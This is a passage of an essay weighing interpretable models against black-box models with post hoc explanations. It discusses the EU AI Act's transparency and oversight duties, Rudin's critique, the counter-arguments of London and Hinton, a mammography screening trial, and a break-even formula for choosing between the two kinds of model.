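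The European Commission's *Article 13* currently requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", provide information that helps deployers interpret its output. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it in any particular situation, and stop it.

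None of this requires an interpretable model. *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* argued that the proposed law neither banned black boxes nor required techniques for explaining them, but *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) interprets the Act as promoting transparency by design over post hoc explanation. The final wording fits the first interpretation better. Article 14 requires that people understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", which test results and a good manual can convey. It also mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available", which could include post hoc explanations. It lets people override the system's output in a particular case, but doesn't require that anyone be able to edit a rule.

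Under the EU AI Act, companies will also have to document a system's design, logic and parameters, as *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) explains. A scorecard is easier to document than a neural network, but the Act allows both.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them in July 2026:

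| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

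The European Commission's *Article 86* also gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the listed uses, so being a medical device isn't enough to bring a system under it. The amendment doesn't postpone this article by name, but it does postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

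### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The law lets organisations pair a black box with a post hoc explanation, so the quality of these explanations matters. Rudin argues that they must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If an explanation matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

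Even an explanation that matches all of a model's predictions can give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. A simpler model that uses race might closely match its predictions, but would wrongly imply that the original model predicted someone's re-arrest because he was black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would rather call such results "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

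Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the prediction, but it doesn't show how the network used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a flute.

She also worries about facts that aren't in the data. The seriousness of the current crime isn't an input to COMPAS, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know it's left out. They could learn this from a published list of inputs. But to avoid counting the same thing twice, a judge would also need to know how much weight each input has, and that requires a readable model.

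*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) supports part of her case. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. It also argues that a company fails Article 13 if it relies on a ranking from a single model and the "most important" feature changes whenever someone retrains that model. The paper presents this as its own interpretation, which no regulator has reviewed.

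Even in a readable model, retraining can shift an effect from one feature to a related one. In an additive model, for example, the effect of asthma can move to inhaler use. But each version's curves describe exactly what that version does, so an expert who edits them knows how its predictions will change.

How much these objections matter depends on what the explanation is for. Someone searching a model for faults can use explanations that are right nine times in ten, because they can check each suspected fault by running the model on altered cases. But a lender who sends equally reliable explanations to ten refused applicants has probably misled one of them.

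### The case for demonstrated reliability

The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine has never depended on understanding as much as Rudin's position suggests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible theories have also led them to give treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, London thinks a system's demonstrated accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it. He would limit each system to the tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate.

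The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm argues in *In Defense of the Black Box* (2019) that black boxes are worth using when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, when they give the best results, or when they produce ideas for people to investigate. She also points out that we constantly rely on human judgement even though it is hard to explain.

In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine that they had cancer, and that a human surgeon cured 80% of patients while an AI surgeon cured 90% but couldn't explain how it worked. Would they want the AI surgeon to be illegal? A ban would mean ten fewer cures for every hundred patients, and few people would accept that to get an explanation.

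Hinton assumes, however, that we already know the 90% cure rate is real. A rate measured in operations on similar patients is strong evidence. Nobody had such evidence that the Pittsburgh network could safely choose which patients stayed at home, so it would have failed London's test as well as Rudin's. Hinton also leaves out a third surgeon, who cures 89% of patients and whose methods a colleague can check. Rudin usually answers that such an alternative is possible but nobody has tried hard enough to build it.

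### A trial instead of a reading

In breast cancer screening, researchers have tested a black box by its results. Gommers and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Two radiologists read some women's mammograms in the usual way. For the other women, a program scored each mammogram, and radiologists used its results. Radiologists with the program found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the program, though that difference could easily be chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

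Nobody had to understand the program's network to learn this, and inspecting it couldn't have provided the same evidence. An expert who inspects a model can judge whether its rules look sensible, but can't tell how radiologists will respond to its advice, whether they will become careless, or whether patients will be better off. A trial measures the combined effect. Its result also includes the harm from common faults that nobody thought to look for, because missed cancers worsen the result whatever their cause.

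The trial tested radiologists working with the program, so it doesn't show how safe the program would be alone. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more deaths, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The result applies to the version the researchers tested, on the machines and patients they had.

An average can also hide a serious fault that affects a small group. Suppose the program missed every cancer in 1% of women, perhaps those with an unusual implant, and 8 in every 1,000 women had cancer (invented figures). Of the roughly 53,000 women screened with the program, about 530 would be in this group, and only about four of them would have cancer. Missing all four would lower the share of cancers detected overall by about one percentage point, so the program would still look much better than ordinary screening.

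An expert who reads a model can notice a bad rule about a rare condition before enough patients have died to reveal the error, and can judge whether the rule would still make sense at another hospital.

Experts can inspect little of how a model reads mammograms, even with a concept bottleneck, so a large trial and close monitoring afterwards protect patients better than inspection does. If the model uses a table of patient records instead, a hospital can inspect and edit it first, then run a trial of the edited version.

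### Calculating the break-even point

One can put these arguments into a simple rule. Choose the readable model if

*q* × *d* × *H* > *B*

Here *q* is the chance the model has a serious hidden fault, *d* is the chance that experts who read the model will find and fix the fault, *H* is the harm the fault would do, and *B* is the benefit lost by giving up accuracy. *H* and *B* have to be in the same unit, such as patients seriously harmed over the years a hospital uses the model.

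Suppose that the more accurate model would spare 5 patients, a hidden fault would harm 200, and experts would catch half of such faults. The break-even value of *q* is then 5 / (0.5 × 200), or 5%. If the hospital thinks a serious fault is more likely than that, it should choose the readable model. Changing the other inputs moves the answer a long way:

| Case | *B* | *H* | *d* | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
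| Starting point | 5 | 200 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Smaller loss of accuracy | 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Larger loss of accuracy | 20 | 200 | 0.5 | 20% |
| More harmful fault | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Less harmful fault | 5 | 50 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Experts miss most faults | 5 | 200 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Less harmful fault, and experts miss most | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 100% |

In the last case, the hospital would break even only if it were certain that the model had a fault. Holm's first kind of acceptable black box, whose mistakes do little harm, corresponds to a small *H*.

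The rule leaves out two things that favour the black box. First, experts sometimes make bad edits, and the expected harm from those edits should be added to *B*. If bad edits would harm 3 patients, the break-even chance rises from 5% to 8%. Second, testing can also find faults in a black box, as Liu and Yang's language model did when it found nearly all the flaws they had planted. *d* should therefore be how much more likely experts are to catch a fault by reading the model than by testing it. If reading would catch half of all faults and testing would catch 30%, *d* is 0.2 and the break-even chance rises from 5% to 12.5%.

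A trial changes *q*. Suppose that a hospital starts with a 10% suspicion that its black box has a serious fault, and runs a trial that would reveal such a fault 80% of the time. If the trial finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2%

That is below the 5% in the starting case, so the hospital should now prefer the black box. But if the suspected fault concerns a rare condition and the trial had only a 10% chance of revealing it, the probability that the fault exists falls only slightly, to 9.1%, and the readable model is still the better choice.

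*B* is the easiest of the four inputs to estimate because a hospital can measure it on its own records. However, patterns like the asthma rule can inflate the black box's lead. *H* depends on what people use the model to decide.

The other two, *q* and *d*, are much less certain. Nobody seems to have surveyed how often models in use contain serious hidden faults. Several suspicious patterns in the pneumonia model suggest that *q* is high for models trained on the records of treated patients, but one dataset isn't enough to estimate a percentage. Experiments on how well experts read graphs don't directly measure how often they find and correctly fix a fault in practice. If *q* could be anywhere from 2% to 30% and *d* anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, then with *H* at 200 the expected protection ranges from 0.8 patients to 36. A benefit of 5 is well inside that range, so the rule doesn't determine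 which model to choose.

A hospital can narrow the range for *d* by planting faults in copies of a readable model and counting how many its own doctors find and repair. Rudin has proposed two rules for regulators. The milder would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would help buyers estimate *B*. The stricter would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. In those cases *B* is zero, and even a small chance of catching a serious fault justifies the readable model, unless it costs a lot to build.

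Rudin concedes that an interpretable model is often harder to build. The computation is difficult, experts have to help design the model, and many organisations have no one with the right training. Companies may also earn less from a model that anyone can copy. She thinks the extra work is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes decision, which is plausible for a hospital that will use the model on thousands of patients. She is less convincing when she dismisses the worry that people will game a model they can read. She argues that a well-designed credit score should improve only when the borrower becomes more creditworthy. But a borrower who learns that recent credit inquiries lower his score can avoid them for six months without becoming more likely to repay. A lender that publishes its model may therefore lose some accuracy, and tests on old records would not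 reveal the loss.
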